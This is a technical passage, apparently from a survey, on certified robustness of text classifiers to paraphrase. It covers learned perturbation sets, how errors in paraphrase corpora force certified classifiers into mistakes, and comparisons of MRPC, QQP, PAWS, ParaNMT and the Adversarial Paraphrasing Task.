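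SCPN paraphrased a line about there being no pleasure in watching a child suffer as "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure." It can also force a sentence into an unsuitable structure, as when it turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into the question "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?"

Templates make a convenient perturbation set. If T is a fixed list of templates and g(t, x) is SCPN's output for the template t, then

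S(x) = { g(t, x) : t ∈ T }

Iyyer and colleagues used the twenty most common templates in ParaNMT, which give at most twenty sentences per input. Running a classifier on all of these sentences can certify it with no smoothing and no chance of error. The set is also easier to describe than a ball of codes, because each template specifies a sentence structure. But the top two levels of SCPN's output parse matched the requested template only 51.6% of the time, so describing the set by its templates would be only partly accurate.

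Crowd workers rated 100 of SCPN's outputs, all for sentences where the requested structure differed from the original's. They judged 62% to be grammatical paraphrases, 19% ungrammatical paraphrases and 18% not paraphrases. Plain back-translation did about as well, with 65%, 17% and 18%. Noise in ParaNMT may explain some of the failures. These figures are for outputs that had passed a filter for similarity and shared word sequences, which would have removed bolder rewordings along with some of the errors.

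Iyyer and colleagues then tested classifiers on two tasks, judging whether a film review is positive (SST) and how two short sentences are logically related (SICK). They counted an example as broken if the classifier was right about the original but wrong about at least one of ten paraphrases. Then they added paraphrases to the training data and repeated the test.

| Task | Source of paraphrases | Attacks that kept the correct label | Broken before | Broken after | Test accuracy before and after |
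|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 77.1% | 41.8% | 31.4% | 83.1%, 83.0% |
| SST | Back-translation | 68.1% | 20.2% | 20.0% | 83.1%, 82.3% |
| SICK | SCPN | 77.7% | 33.8% | 19.8% | 82.1%, 82.7% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 81.0% | 20.4% | 11.2% | 82.1%, 82.0% |

Training on SCPN's paraphrases made both classifiers more robust with almost no loss of accuracy. But on reviews, paraphrasing still changed the classifier's prediction for nearly a third of the examples, even though the training and test paraphrases came from the same templates. The classifier may have been right in some of those cases, because people gave about 23% of the successful attacks a different label from the original. Iyyer and colleagues also note that their test shows robustness only to the templates they used.

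The most useful result for a learned perturbation set comes from a version of SCPN trained without the grammatical trees. It mostly kept the input's structure and replaced a few words, and 38.6% of its outputs had the same template as the input. ParaNMT contains enough structural changes to train the full SCPN, so a lack of examples doesn't explain this result. Without a signal specifying which change to make, a generator tends to produce the safest one. A corpus can therefore contain a kind of rewording that rarely appears in the perturbation set built from it.

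### Fine-tuning a language model on seven corpora

More recent generators start from a pretrained language model. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Their 560,550 training pairs came from seven corpora, each with its own definition of a paraphrase: MRPC, the positive pairs in QQP, a filtered part of ParaNMT, the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task, TwitterPPDB, another collection of tweets, and PARADE, a corpus about computer science.

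They then removed pairs that shared more than 50% of their single words or 70% of their three-word sequences, pairs whose shared words were less than 50% reordered, and pairs with an embedding similarity below 50%. This left 96,073 pairs (17%). Three of the four filters favour large changes in wording or word order, and the similarity threshold is low, so the filtering probably removed few of the pairs whose facts differed.

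A second stage, reinforcement learning, trained the generator to fool a particular classifier. For a text x with correct label y and a rewording x̂, the generator received

reward = ½ · (1 − p(y | x̂)) + ½ · MI(x, x̂)

The first part grows as the classifier loses confidence in the right label. MI is the average of two probabilities from an entailment network: that x̂ follows from x, and that x follows from x̂. Kassem and Saad's method, TPRL, discards rewordings with an MI below 0.5. This threshold is looser than Nighojkar and Licato's rule, which requires implication in both directions. A rewording that follows from the original with probability 1 but implies it with probability 0 scores exactly 0.5 and passes, so the generator can drop facts.

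On film reviews, the average MI was between 0.85 and 0.90, but when three annotators checked 36 of TPRL's rewordings, they found that only 72% still expressed the original sentiment. With so few samples, the true share could be anywhere from about 56% to 84%. Judging sentiment is also easier than judging whether the meaning survived, because a rewording can change the meaning and keep the sentiment. In one of the paper's examples, a review praises *The Bourne Identity* for proving that "a fresh take is always possible". In TPRL's version, the film proves that "you dont need to reinvent the wheel". Both are positive, but they praise the film for nearly opposite reasons.

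The same annotators found that only 51.5% of SCPN's rewordings kept the sentiment, compared with 77.1% in Iyyer and colleagues' test. For each review, Kassem and Saad had chosen from ten SCPN outputs the one that best combined high MI with confusing the classifier. This probably favored outputs whose sentiment had changed, since a good classifier should label those differently. TPRL's reward favors the same kind of output during training.

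Adding TPRL's rewordings to the training data raised accuracy on its attacks from about 38% to 45%, averaged over five classifiers. The human check suggests that about a quarter of the attacks changed the correct label, in which case no classifier should get a perfect score on this test. TPRL's outputs depend on the classifier under attack, so it is better suited to finding weak points in a perturbation set than to defining one.

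### What pretraining already supplies

Kassem and Saad did not train the same network without pretraining, so their results don't show how much the seven corpora contributed. Krishna and colleagues made this kind of comparison using their 74,550 filtered ParaNMT pairs. They tested style transfer, where one model paraphrases a sentence and a second rewrites the paraphrase in the target style. When they replaced pretrained GPT-2 with LSTMs trained from scratch in both steps, similarity of meaning fell from 72.5 to 43.8 on a formality task and from 56.4 to 26.7 on a Shakespeare task. They suspect that a network cannot learn to paraphrase well from so few pairs without pretraining. At this scale, most of the ability to keep the meaning seems to come from pretraining.

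The pairs still affect how much the outputs differ from the input. Krishna and colleagues trained another GPT-2 paraphraser on ParaNMT pairs not filtered for variety. It copied more of its input and shuffled only 6% of the words, compared with 27% for the model trained on the varied pairs. Similarity on the formality task rose to 79.5, mainly because of this copying.

Both paraphrasers also removed much of the original style. A classifier correctly identified the style of 88.9% of the original sentences, but only 42.5% after the varied paraphraser rewrote them and 51.5% after the other paraphraser did. The filter for variety therefore accounts for only a small part of ParaNMT's standardising effect.

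When the models always generated the most probable next word, crowd workers judged 76% of the output sentences on the formality task and 79% on the Shakespeare task to be paraphrases. When the models sampled words more freely, these shares fell to 57% and 54%. Pretraining did not remove the trade-off between variety and meaning that the autoencoders show.

The errors are often hard to trace to a source. GPT-2 turned a machine "made of little straws of carbon" into one made of straw, and "Knoxville aint for me" into "I'm not in Knoxville." These errors may come from ParaNMT, which has many pairs that lose meaning in similar ways, or GPT-2 may have processed the sentences incorrectly. Pretraining can also cause a generator to add facts as well as lose them. Kassem and Saad consider it an advantage that a language model adds new information about the things a text mentions, but a perturbation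 set needs a generator that adds nothing.

Roy and Grangier used no paraphrase pairs and trained an autoencoder only to reproduce ordinary English sentences. In a blind comparison, raters preferred its outputs 32% of the time, those of a system that translates into German and back 37%, and those of a similar system trained without parallel text 28%. The autoencoder still made serious mistakes. For example, it turned a sentence about leaders who criticise countries for not keeping a promise to provide funds into one about helping countries keep a pledge "not to provide funds".

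Current language models can paraphrase on request, without fine-tuning on a paraphrase corpus. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to reword chatbot answers with as little overlap as possible, and 39 of the 40 results checked by hand kept the meaning. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), two other language models judged Claude's rewordings of 250 collections of tweets and accepted 94.8% on average. Neither test used single sentences, and the second had no human judges. Even so, both rates are well above the 82% of SCPN's outputs that people accepted as paraphrases, whether or not they were grammatical.

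A prompted model can generate paraphrases without being trained on a paraphrase corpus. The corpus could instead provide held-out pairs for testing whether the perturbation set covers the rewordings people use. There would be no ball of codes to certify, but one could fix a list of instructions and random seeds and check every output, as with SCPN's templates. The set would then depend on that list and the exact model version, so updating the model could change the set even if the corpus stayed the same.

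## What wrong pairs do to a robustness guarantee

All the paraphrase generators tested so far return some sentences that differ in meaning from the original. These sentences harm a robustness guarantee only when their correct answer also differs from the original's, because the guarantee then forces the classifier to make a mistake.

### How a certificate can prove an error

Write c(x) for the correct answer to a text x, and f(x) for the classifier's answer. Suppose S(x) contains a sentence x′ whose correct answer differs from that of x. Suppose also that the classifier is right about x and has a certificate over S(x), so it gives x′ the same answer. Then

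f(x′) = f(x) = c(x) ≠ c(x′)

and the classifier is wrong about x′.

For example, a travel site might use a classifier to read the destination from each request. The correct output is Florida for "flights from New York to Florida" and New York for "flights from Florida to New York". If a generator trained on swaps wrongly labelled as paraphrases puts the second request in the perturbation set for the first, a certified classifier that gets the first one right will output "Florida" for both. The site will then offer the second customer flights to Florida instead of New York.

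A wrong pair can put a request that needs a different answer into the original request's perturbation set. If a classifier gives the same answer over the whole set, its certificate is still valid. But a classifier that answers both requests correctly cannot be certified on the original. A developer may mistake the missing certificate for a weakness and train the classifier until it passes, replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

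The same reasoning limits the score that a good classifier can reach on a test set. Let π be the share of test inputs whose sets contain a sentence with a different correct answer, and let A be the share on which the classifier is both correct and certified. If the classifier makes no mistakes, A can't exceed 1 − π. If A is higher, then for at least A + π − 1 of the inputs, the certificate guarantees that the classifier is wrong on some other sentence in the set. With π = 30% and A = 80%, this happens for at least 10% of the inputs.

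Chen, Ji and Evans (*Balanced Adversarial Training*, 2022) illustrate this argument for images and credit it to earlier work by Tramèr and colleagues. If some images within the permitted distance of a picture have a different correct answer, a model that is robust over that distance must get those images wrong.

Hand-defined sets can have the same fault. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) certifies classifiers against word reordering, defined as moving the word at each position to any other position. That definition includes the swapped flight request. This probably did little harm in the paper's tests on news articles and on Amazon and IMDB reviews, where word order seldom decides the class.

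### The same change in different tasks

A topic classifier should file both flight requests under travel, so the swap is harmless there. Dropping "on Friday" from a request doesn't change its topic or destination, but software that extracts the travel date needs those words.

Even negating a sentence can leave the correct answer unchanged. Casadio and colleagues include negation among the changes they apply to questions about whether the speaker is a robot, and "Are you a chatbot?" and "Aren't you a chatbot?" mean the same thing. But adding "not" to a film review would usually reverse the correct answer.

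The human ratings mentioned earlier show how much the task matters. The rated pairs included 50 robot questions and 50 medical questions reworded by Vicuna, an open chatbot. The table gives both annotators' figures.

| Judgement | Robot questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning in the lower half of a four-point similarity scale | 26% and 24% | 26% and 30% |
| Class label now wrong | 20% and 24% | 4% and 0% |
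| Unsure about the label | 2% and 6% | 8% and 26% |

In both collections, about a quarter of the rewordings lost much of the original meaning, but the class changed far more often in the robot questions. Vicuna reworded "Hair loss!" as "Baldness is upon thee!", which is still medical. It also added low blood sugar to a question about headaches from eating too little. Casadio and colleagues note that such additions would matter more for a classifier that grades medical questions by risk. The second annotator was unsure about a quarter of the medical labels, so the true difference in how often the class changed may be smaller.

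The rate of label noise in a corpus is a poor guide to how much that noise damages a particular guarantee. To estimate that damage, someone would have to check a sample of the generator's outputs against the task's own labels.

### A small error rate can affect most inputs

If each output has a probability p of changing the meaning, and errors are independent, then n outputs contain at least one error with probability

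1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In ParaNMT's best score band, 14% of the pairs fell short of the top rating. If each output independently had a 14% chance of changing the meaning, the probability of at least one changed meaning would be 53% for five outputs, 78% for ten, and 95% for twenty, the number that SCPN's templates can produce. Keeping that probability below 5% for ten outputs would require an error rate of about 0.5%.

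A ball of codes may produce many sentences, and even at an error rate of 1%, a hundred independent outputs have a 63% chance of containing at least one error. A certificate also covers codes that random sampling almost never draws, so an error rate measured on random outputs may not apply to the whole set.

The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly and independently, which is unlikely because some sentences are harder to reword than others. If all the errors fell on 14% of the inputs and every rewording of those inputs was wrong, only 14% of the sets would contain an error, however large the sets were.

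But errors can also be spread so that they affect more inputs than the formula predicts. Suppose a generator applies seven templates to each input, and one of them, perhaps the one that turns statements into questions, always changes the meaning. One output in seven (about 14%) is wrong, but every set contains an error. The same average error rate can therefore leave errors in anywhere from 14% to 100% of the sets, and the only way to find out how many are affected is to measure the rate for each input.

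The calculation also counts changes of meaning that leave the correct answer the same. If only a third of the changes altered the correct answer, the probability of at least one harmful sentence would be about 21% for five outputs and 38% for ten.

### Why the same errors matter less in data augmentation

In data augmentation, developers add paraphrases to the training data, give each one the label of its original, and train the model to lower the average loss. If 14% of the paraphrases of a group of similar texts have the wrong label, the right answer usually still gives the lowest average loss, because the other 86% are labeled correctly.

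*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) uses paraphrases in this way to train a detector of AI-written text, and keeps only those with an embedding similarity of at least 0.85. Lower thresholds let in rewrites that changed the meaning, and higher ones removed useful variety. This is a reasonable compromise for augmentation, even if a few bad rewrites get through. In this task, a faithful paraphrase can also be harmful, since human text reworded by a machine is arguably no longer human writing.

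Averaging doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies how language models distort the certainty of a text when they rewrite it. If a generator regularly turned "may cause" into "causes", a classifier that separates speculation from fact would learn the wrong rule from augmentation too.

Augmentation alone may not produce many certificates. Casadio and colleagues drew a box around the embeddings of each sentence and its rewordings, then tried to prove that a small network gave the same answer everywhere in the box. When Polyjuice, another rewriting model, reworded medical questions, their verifier succeeded on 61.6% of the boxes after ordinary training, but only 38.2% after augmentation with the same kind of rewordings. After adversarial training, which searches each box for the point with the highest loss and trains on it, the verifier succeeded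 on 82.2%.

This kind of search makes wrong pairs especially harmful. When a network classifies well, a sentence whose correct label differs from the original's will tend to have a high loss under the original's label. The search is therefore likely to find that sentence, and training then pushes the network towards the wrong label.

Casadio and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With their smallest encoder, adversarial training raised the share of robot questions that the network recognised from 91% to 99%, but the share of its positive answers that were correct fell from 96% to 85%. With their largest encoder, that second share fell from 97% to 60%. For medical questions, where rewordings rarely changed the class, it fell from 95% to 93% with the smallest encoder and from 93% to 86% with the largest. Wrong rewordings are probably only part of the explanation, because all the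 encoders received the same ones. The larger encoders also produced far larger boxes, which leave more room for unrelated sentences.

### The blind spot of held-out pairs

The usual check on a learned set is to search it for held-out paraphrases, as the necessary subset property requires. If the held-out pairs come from the same corpus as the training pairs, they contain the same kinds of error.

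Suppose 14% of a corpus's positive pairs are wrong. A perfect generator, which returns every true paraphrase and nothing else, would cover at most 86% of the held-out pairs. A generator that had also learned to reproduce the wrong pairs could cover all of them. Anyone choosing between the two by coverage would pick the faulty one, and a larger test set from the same corpus would only increase their confidence in that choice.

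The classifier's ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault either, because it is measured only on the original sentences, and the forced mistakes are on other sentences in their perturbation sets.

Attack tests can also mislead because some successful attacks change the correct answer, as with SCPN and TPRL. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, therefore reports one rate for all attacks and another for those that keep the correct label. It warns that the first rate alone can overstate how often the attacks expose real errors.

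People can find the fault by labeling outputs for the task, but they need to check many. If they find no errors in 300 random outputs, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, with independent errors, nearly 10% of ten-sentence sets would contain at least one error.

Known negative pairs allow a check that takes less effort. The search suggested earlier for training, which looks in the ball for a code that produces a swapped PAWS sentence, can also test a finished set. Finding such a code shows that the set contains an error, but failing to find one gives no evidence about other kinds of change, such as dropped facts.

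### Robustness to synonyms and blindness to antonyms

The proof concerns wrong sentences inside the set. Chen, Ji and Evans, who also built the signed graph for QQP, tested whether robustness training makes a classifier over-invariant in practice.

They used SAFER, a certified training method that randomly replaces words with synonyms at each step. The synonyms were nearest neighbours in a word-vector space with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. They trained BERT and RoBERTa for 15 rounds on several tasks, including MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

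They then attacked each model in two ways. A synonym attack could replace any number of words and succeeded if the model's answer changed. An antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite, taken from WordNet, and succeeded if the model's answer stayed the same. They left out neutral MNLI pairs and non-duplicate question pairs, because an antonym would seldom change the correct label for these. In one example, the first question is about the difference between analog and digital systems, and the attack changes "difference" to "sameness". BERT still classified it as a duplicate of a question about the main difference, with 97.6% confidence.

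The table gives the results for BERT. The remedy in the last row for each task is their own method, Balanced Adversarial Training.

| Task | Training | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 84.0% |
| MNLI | SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 83.8% |
| MNLI | remedy | 25.7% | 34.3% | 84.7% |
| QQP | ordinary | 21.2% | 44.9% | 90.8% |
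| QQP | SAFER | 4.8% | 50.1% | 90.9% |
| QQP | remedy | 15.7% | 16.2% | 90.8% |
| MRPC | ordinary | 8.2% | 67.8% | 85.4% |
| MRPC | SAFER | 3.2% | 77.2% | 85.6% |
| MRPC | remedy | 6.6% | 45.2% | 85.1% |

SAFER made the model much more robust to synonyms but somewhat less sensitive to antonyms on all three tasks, while ordinary accuracy barely changed. RoBERTa's antonym rate on MNLI rose more, from 55.9% to 67.2%. The appendix curves show the same trade-off developing on QQP during training.

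However, most of the over-invariance existed before SAFER. More than half of the antonym attacks on MNLI already succeeded after ordinary training, and SAFER raised the success rate by about six points. Some of those successes aren't real errors. Chen, Ji and Evans point out that changing "the weather is great" to "the weather is bad" can leave the correct answer unchanged if the conclusion depends on another part of the sentence.

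The trade-off also depends on the training method and the attack. Conventional adversarial training on synonyms cut BERT's synonym rate on MNLI to 21.7% without raising its antonym rate, and lowered both rates on QQP. When the attack added or removed a negation instead of using an antonym, SAFER increased the attack's success rate on QQP but had no significant effect on MNLI.

The remedy trains on three versions of each text: the original, one with synonyms and one with an antonym. An extra penalty pulls the model's internal vectors for the first two together and pushes the third away. In the variant shown in the table, the penalty shrinks the farther the antonym version is from the original compared with the synonym version. That variant cut the antonym rate on MNLI to 34.3% but lost more than half of SAFER's gain against synonyms.

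All these figures are attack success rates, not certificates, and the training sets came from synonym lists rather than a generator trained on paraphrases. The experiment also doesn't separate two possible causes of the over-invariance. The lists may have contained words that change the meaning, since the paper gives replacing "race" with "competition" in "the whole race of human kind" as an example of a bad swap. Or the model may have learned from good synonyms that changing a single word seldom matters, and applied this to antonyms outside the lists. If the second cause matters, cleaning a paraphrase corpus would prevent the errors that the proof describes but would not fully protect against over-invariance. A developer would still need negative pairs, such as those in PAWS, to train the classifier.

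### Certificates over reworded text so far

As of late 2026, no published certificate appears to use a perturbation set from a generator trained on a paraphrase corpus. The closest work is by Casadio and colleagues, who built each box from a sentence and up to 16 altered versions: five with changed characters, up to six with changed words and five reworded by Vicuna. After removing versions with an embedding similarity of 0.6 or less, they verified 73.5% of 989 boxes for medical questions and 21.9% of 3,400 for robot questions. They also contributed a benchmark built this way to a yearly competition for verification software, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still lists results for it.

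They report that the verified boxes contain 70.6% of the medical rewordings, but these were probably the same rewordings they had used to build the boxes. The total of 15,530 rewordings equals the number they generated from 989 questions, and for nearly every network the share of rewordings covered is close to the share of boxes verified. The 70.6% therefore seems to be weak evidence of how well the boxes would cover new wordings.

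They also checked the boxes for sentences from other classes, which most work on certified text classifiers does not do. The embedding error, the share of boxes containing at least one such sentence, was at most 0.09%, or 3 of 3,400 boxes. One box, for a question about being a robot, contained "You a chump", so the network is guaranteed to classify this insult as a question about its identity.

The low embedding error is less reassuring than it looks. Only about 744 of the 3,400 boxes were verified for that network, and if the count covers only those, the rate is 0.4%. More importantly, the embedding error does not count the errors that wrong pairs cause. The test sentences were rewordings of questions that were not about robots, so a rewording of a robot question that was no longer a robot question counted as a correct member of its box. The annotators found that 20% to 24% of their Vicuna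 sample were such rewordings.

Boxes drawn around whole classes of text can also make a good classifier look faulty. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) drew boxes around a network's internal vectors for 10,000 harmful texts and found that every set of boxes contained "safety holes", points the network classified as harmless. But for a classifier based on GPT-2, roughly half of 100 harmless test texts fell inside a single box built from 9,900 of the harmful ones. Even a perfect classifier would have holes in that box, because it would correctly classify those texts as harmless. Kezins and colleagues cannot turn the points back into text to see which holes are real.

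Other recent certificates limit how many words change but don't require the meaning to stay the same. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) create random variants for smoothing with synonyms from WordNet, group the variants by meaning and keep the largest group. They also warn that an earlier method had a language model fill in missing words without checking them. But their certificate covers every text that differs from the input in up to d words, whatever the new words are. In their example about an airline's "thoughtful" response to delays, changing that word to "thoughtless" is within a radius of one. They also apply the method to mathematical word problems, but if changing one number in a problem changes the solution, a solver that is always right could not earn a certificate of radius one for it.

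*CERT-ED* (2024) certifies classifiers against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, so adding "not" counts as only one edit. *AdaptDel* (2025) varies the rate at which this kind of method deletes words during smoothing, and tests the result against five attacks on words and characters. Zhang, Hong and colleagues deliberately exclude attacks that paraphrase whole sentences, because it is difficult to preserve meaning in such attacks.

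A guarantee can tolerate some wrong pairs if it covers typical rewordings instead of all of them. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) have a model return a set of possible answers to a multiple-choice question. The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%, averaged over questions and random rewordings. They score each answer across several paraphrases, using the average, a weighted average or the worst case. They describe the worst-case score as sensitive to low-quality paraphrases.

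If the developer calibrates the method on questions reworded in the same way as the test questions, the guarantee requires no further assumption about the paraphrases. If only the test questions are reworded, the guarantee requires what Xin and colleagues call distributional closedness, which means that rewording a paraphrase gives the same possible results with the same probabilities as rewording the original. A generator that drops facts violates this condition. If it drops "on Friday" from a flight request, rewordings of that paraphrase are unlikely to mention Friday, while rewordings of the original often will.

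Wrong paraphrases lower this guarantee by at most the paraphrase error rate. The guarantee covers the original question's answer, so if 14% of the rewordings change the correct answer, a 90% guarantee still leaves at least a 76% chance that the set contains the correct answer to the reworded question. This loss doesn't grow with the number of possible rewordings. The tradeoff is that the guarantee doesn't protect against an attacker who tries many rewordings and sends the one that works.

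## The corpora side by side: what each guarantee would say

A generator learns a different notion of "the same" from each corpus. The table compares the four older corpora with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task, which has the strictest written rule among the newer corpora.

| Corpus | Source text | Rule for a positive pair | Usable positive pairs | Best evidence on wrong labels | Words shared by positive pairs | Rare or missing changes |
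|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | news | roughly equivalent, with many dates and sums hidden | 3,900 | 90% of 1,604 positives fail a strict check of every detail | 56% | very small edits; pairs with almost no shared words |
| QQP | questions on Quora | one answer would satisfy both | 149,263 | crowd workers rejected 1.0% to 2.6% of positives, having seen only suspicious pairs | 51% | statements, requests, reviews |
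| PAWS | Quora questions, Wikipedia sentences | raters' own idea of a paraphrase | about 36,000 | experts found 6% of 160 labels wrong, counting both kinds of label | 95% (Quora), 85% (Wikipedia) | distant rewordings; added or dropped facts |
| ParaNMT-50M | subtitles and other translated text | both sentences render the same Czech sentence | about 18 million with a score above 0.8 | experts rated 14 of 100 such pairs below "same meaning" | no comparable figure | thoroughly changed word order |
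| Adversarial Paraphrasing Task | news and translated Czech text, reworded by crowd workers | a network finds that each sentence implies the other | 3,232 | single examples, no rate | no comparable figure | small edits, which earned the writers nothing |

The column on wrong labels can't be used to rank the corpora because its figures measure different things. The annotators who re-examined MRPC counted any detail without a counterpart as a failure, while those who re-examined QQP only judged whether two questions were duplicates. Under MRPC's stricter check, the QQP pair about losing weight "in 14 days" and "quickly" would fail. *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus* (2021) also notes that QQP's labels were not designed for paraphrasing. The PAWS figure includes wrong negatives, which do a generator little harm.

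The overlap figures are safer to compare. Peng, Weir and Weeds (2022), in *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders*, divided the number of words the two sentences share by the number that appear in either. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used the same formula for QQP. The overlap of 0.7 that Dolan and Brockett cite for MRPC presumably comes from a different measure.

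### One request, five notions of "the same"

Suppose an airline customer writes, "Please cancel my Tuesday flight from New York to Florida." The rewordings below were invented to illustrate each corpus's rule and are not outputs of a generator.

| Corpus | Rewording that the rule would probably accept | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC | "Please cancel my Thursday flight to Florida, which I booked last month." | the day; New York disappears and a booking date appears |
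| QQP | "How can I cancel a flight?" (for "How do I cancel my Tuesday flight from New York to Florida?") | the day and the route disappear |
| PAWS | "Please cancel my flight to Florida from New York on Tuesday." | only the order |
| ParaNMT-50M | "Please call off the Tuesday flight from New York to Florida." | one passenger's booking becomes the whole flight |
| Adversarial Paraphrasing Task | "My flight to Florida leaves New York on Tuesday, and I'd like you to cancel it." | wording and structure, but no facts |

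MRPC's judges would have seen the same tag in place of "Tuesday" and "Thursday". They also accepted pairs in which one sentence had extra details. Dolan and Brockett give a pair about David Gest suing his wife, Liza Minnelli, for beating him while drunk, in which only one sentence mentions that she threw a lamp at him.

QQP contains no requests, so the customer's message first has to become a question. A help page on cancelling flights would then answer both versions. The ParaNMT rewording is possible because Czech has no articles and often leaves out "my" when the owner is obvious.

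PAWS gives the most reassuring result here. Zhang and colleagues give "Flights to Florida from NYC" as a paraphrase of "Flights from New York to Florida", and the reversed route as an example of a different meaning. The Adversarial Paraphrasing Task's implication rule also keeps every fact, although implication applies only loosely to requests and questions.

A classifier that separates cancellations from new bookings should give the same answer to both sentences in every row. A classifier that extracts the travel date should not, because giving the same answer to both sentences in the MRPC row would cancel the wrong day's flight. If airline staff used the same system, treating the two sentences in the ParaNMT row as equivalent could cancel the flight for everyone on board.

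### The guarantees in plain words

An honest guarantee has to mention the generator as well as its training pairs. For all five corpora, the guarantee can begin, "The prediction stays the same for every rewording in the certified range of a generator trained on ..." The endings differ:

- MRPC: "... news sentences that raters called roughly equivalent without seeing many of the dates and sums."
- QQP: "... questions that annotators thought a single answer would satisfy."
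- PAWS: "... sentences that share nearly all their words and that raters called paraphrases, or whose labels follow from the raters' other judgements."
- ParaNMT-50M: "... English sentences that supposedly translate the same Czech sentence and whose average word vectors are close."
- Adversarial Paraphrasing Task: "... sentences that paid writers reworded and that a neural network judged to imply each other."

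None of these guarantees means that the prediction stays the same under every change that preserves meaning, which is how most people would understand "certified robust to paraphrasing".

### Narrow sets and noisy sets

A guarantee over a narrow perturbation set is weak because it covers few of the rewordings an attacker might try. The customer's request has ten different words. Replacing one of them leaves nine shared words out of eleven, an overlap of 82%, which is already below the PAWS averages. A paraphrase with MRPC's average overlap would replace nearly three of the ten words, and one with QQP's average would replace just over three. A rewording such as "I won't be flying down on Tuesday after all, so take me off the plane" is far outside anything in PAWS.

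QQP is narrow in another way because it contains only questions. Its pairs are varied, but a generator trained on them alone may turn the customer's request into a question or copy it unchanged.

A noisy set makes a guarantee wrong, because a classifier can then be certified only if it makes mistakes. Disclosing the noise doesn't fix this. Even if a developer states that an MRPC-based guarantee includes changes of day, the certified classifier still has to ignore the day. A narrow set is less of a problem, because the developer can state its limits and add a second certificate for something it leaves out, such as synonyms.

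Pairs that make a set look varied can also add noise. Liu and Soh measured how much the vocabulary changes between the two sentences of a pair, and found large changes in MRPC and almost none in PAWS. They traced MRPC's highest values to names and quantities that didn't match, so some of its apparent variety comes from sentences that state different facts.

### Pooling the corpora

Combining the corpora widens the set to include every change that at least one of their rules allows. For the customer's request, the combined set would include a different day because of MRPC, a missing route because of QQP and a cancelled flight because of ParaNMT. A generator could also combine these changes into "Can you call off a Thursday flight?", which isn't a rewording of the original under any of the five rules.

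The corpora also differ in size. If a developer pooled all the usable pairs in the table, about 99% would come from ParaNMT, and the wrong pairs would remain. Sampling equally from each corpus would fix the balance, but it would also leave the wrong pairs in and, if the pool stayed the same size, repeat each MRPC pair more than 900 times.

In *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024) warn against treating paraphrase corpora as interchangeable. They list 25 tasks that the research literature treats as paraphrasing or that fit its definitions, from simplifying a text to dodging a question. They then trained a classifier to sort pairs into five of these tasks. It classified 63% of the Wikipedia pairs in PAWS as simplification, compared with 39% of MRPC. The exact shares are doubtful because the classifier had to assign every pair, including the negatives, to one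 of the five tasks. Some of its training text for simplification also came from Wikipedia, which may explain the high share in PAWS. The warning is still sound, because the corpora's rules clearly differ.

A pooled generator may not even produce much variety. Wang and colleagues compared a generator trained on QQP, PAWS and MRPC with one trained on their own pairs, most of which GPT-3 had written. They scored how many two-word sequences each output shared with its input, on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaged over the sentences of nine language tasks, the pooled generator scored about 85 and the one trained on their own pairs scored 69. On film reviews the scores were 84 and 73. Training on many PAWS pairs makes copying the input a safe way to produce a paraphrase. The typical outputs of a pooled set could therefore vary little, while the ball of codes still contained a sentence with a changed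 day or a missing city.

Pooling corpora also creates new chains of paraphrase pairs. The Quora pairs in PAWS come from QQP questions, so a developer could use one corpus to infer labels in the other. TaPaCo, which covers 73 languages, consists of paraphrases inferred from links between sentences marked as equivalent. According to *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022), a manual check in three languages found that only half to three quarters of the inferred paraphrases were correct. Most of the others were trivial or lost a grammatical distinction.

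A better option is to train a separate generator on each corpus and report a guarantee for each. If each generator has a fixed list of templates, the developer can run the same classifier on every output. A classifier that passes both checks is stable over both sets, and neither generator has learned to combine the changes. This doesn't carry over directly to randomized smoothing, where the certified classifier takes a vote over one generator's outputs, so two generators give two different voting classifiers, each with its own certificate.

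### Filtering everything by one strict rule

A developer could also pool the pairs and keep only those that pass a single strict test, such as mutual implication. Suppose a share w of the pairs is wrong, and the filter accepts a share a of the wrong pairs and a share r of the right ones. The wrong share of what remains is

w·a / ( w·a + (1 − w)·r )

For ParaNMT's best pairs, w, the share that are not paraphrases, is about 14%. When Michail and colleagues asked Llama 3 whether sentences were "semantically equivalent", it accepted 1.2% of non-paraphrases and 65% of plain paraphrases. At these rates, filtering ParaNMT's best pairs with Llama 3 would leave a set in which only 0.3% of pairs are wrong, but it would discard a third of the good ones.

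That estimate is too optimistic, because the 1.2% comes from pairs with fairly clear differences, while a paraphrase corpus contains many pairs whose meanings differ only slightly. If the filter accepted 30% of the wrong pairs, 7% of the pairs it kept would be wrong.

Michail and colleagues also tested near misses, using 338 sentence pairs that people had rated as highly similar. Two annotators, one of them an expert in semantics, accepted 109 of the pairs as paraphrases, so rejecting every pair would have been wrong 32% of the time. Llama 3 was wrong 38% to 56% of the time with the three basic wordings of the question.

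With the "semantically equivalent" wording, the model accepted 59% of the PAWS training pairs, but only 44% have a positive label, so it must have accepted at least 7,000 pairs labelled as non-paraphrases. With every wording, it also rejected "The girl was saddened by the disaster" as a paraphrase of "The disaster saddened the girl". Such a filter would remove harmless passives from the pool and let through some of the swaps that PAWS was built to expose. The best current models would probably make far fewer of these mistakes.

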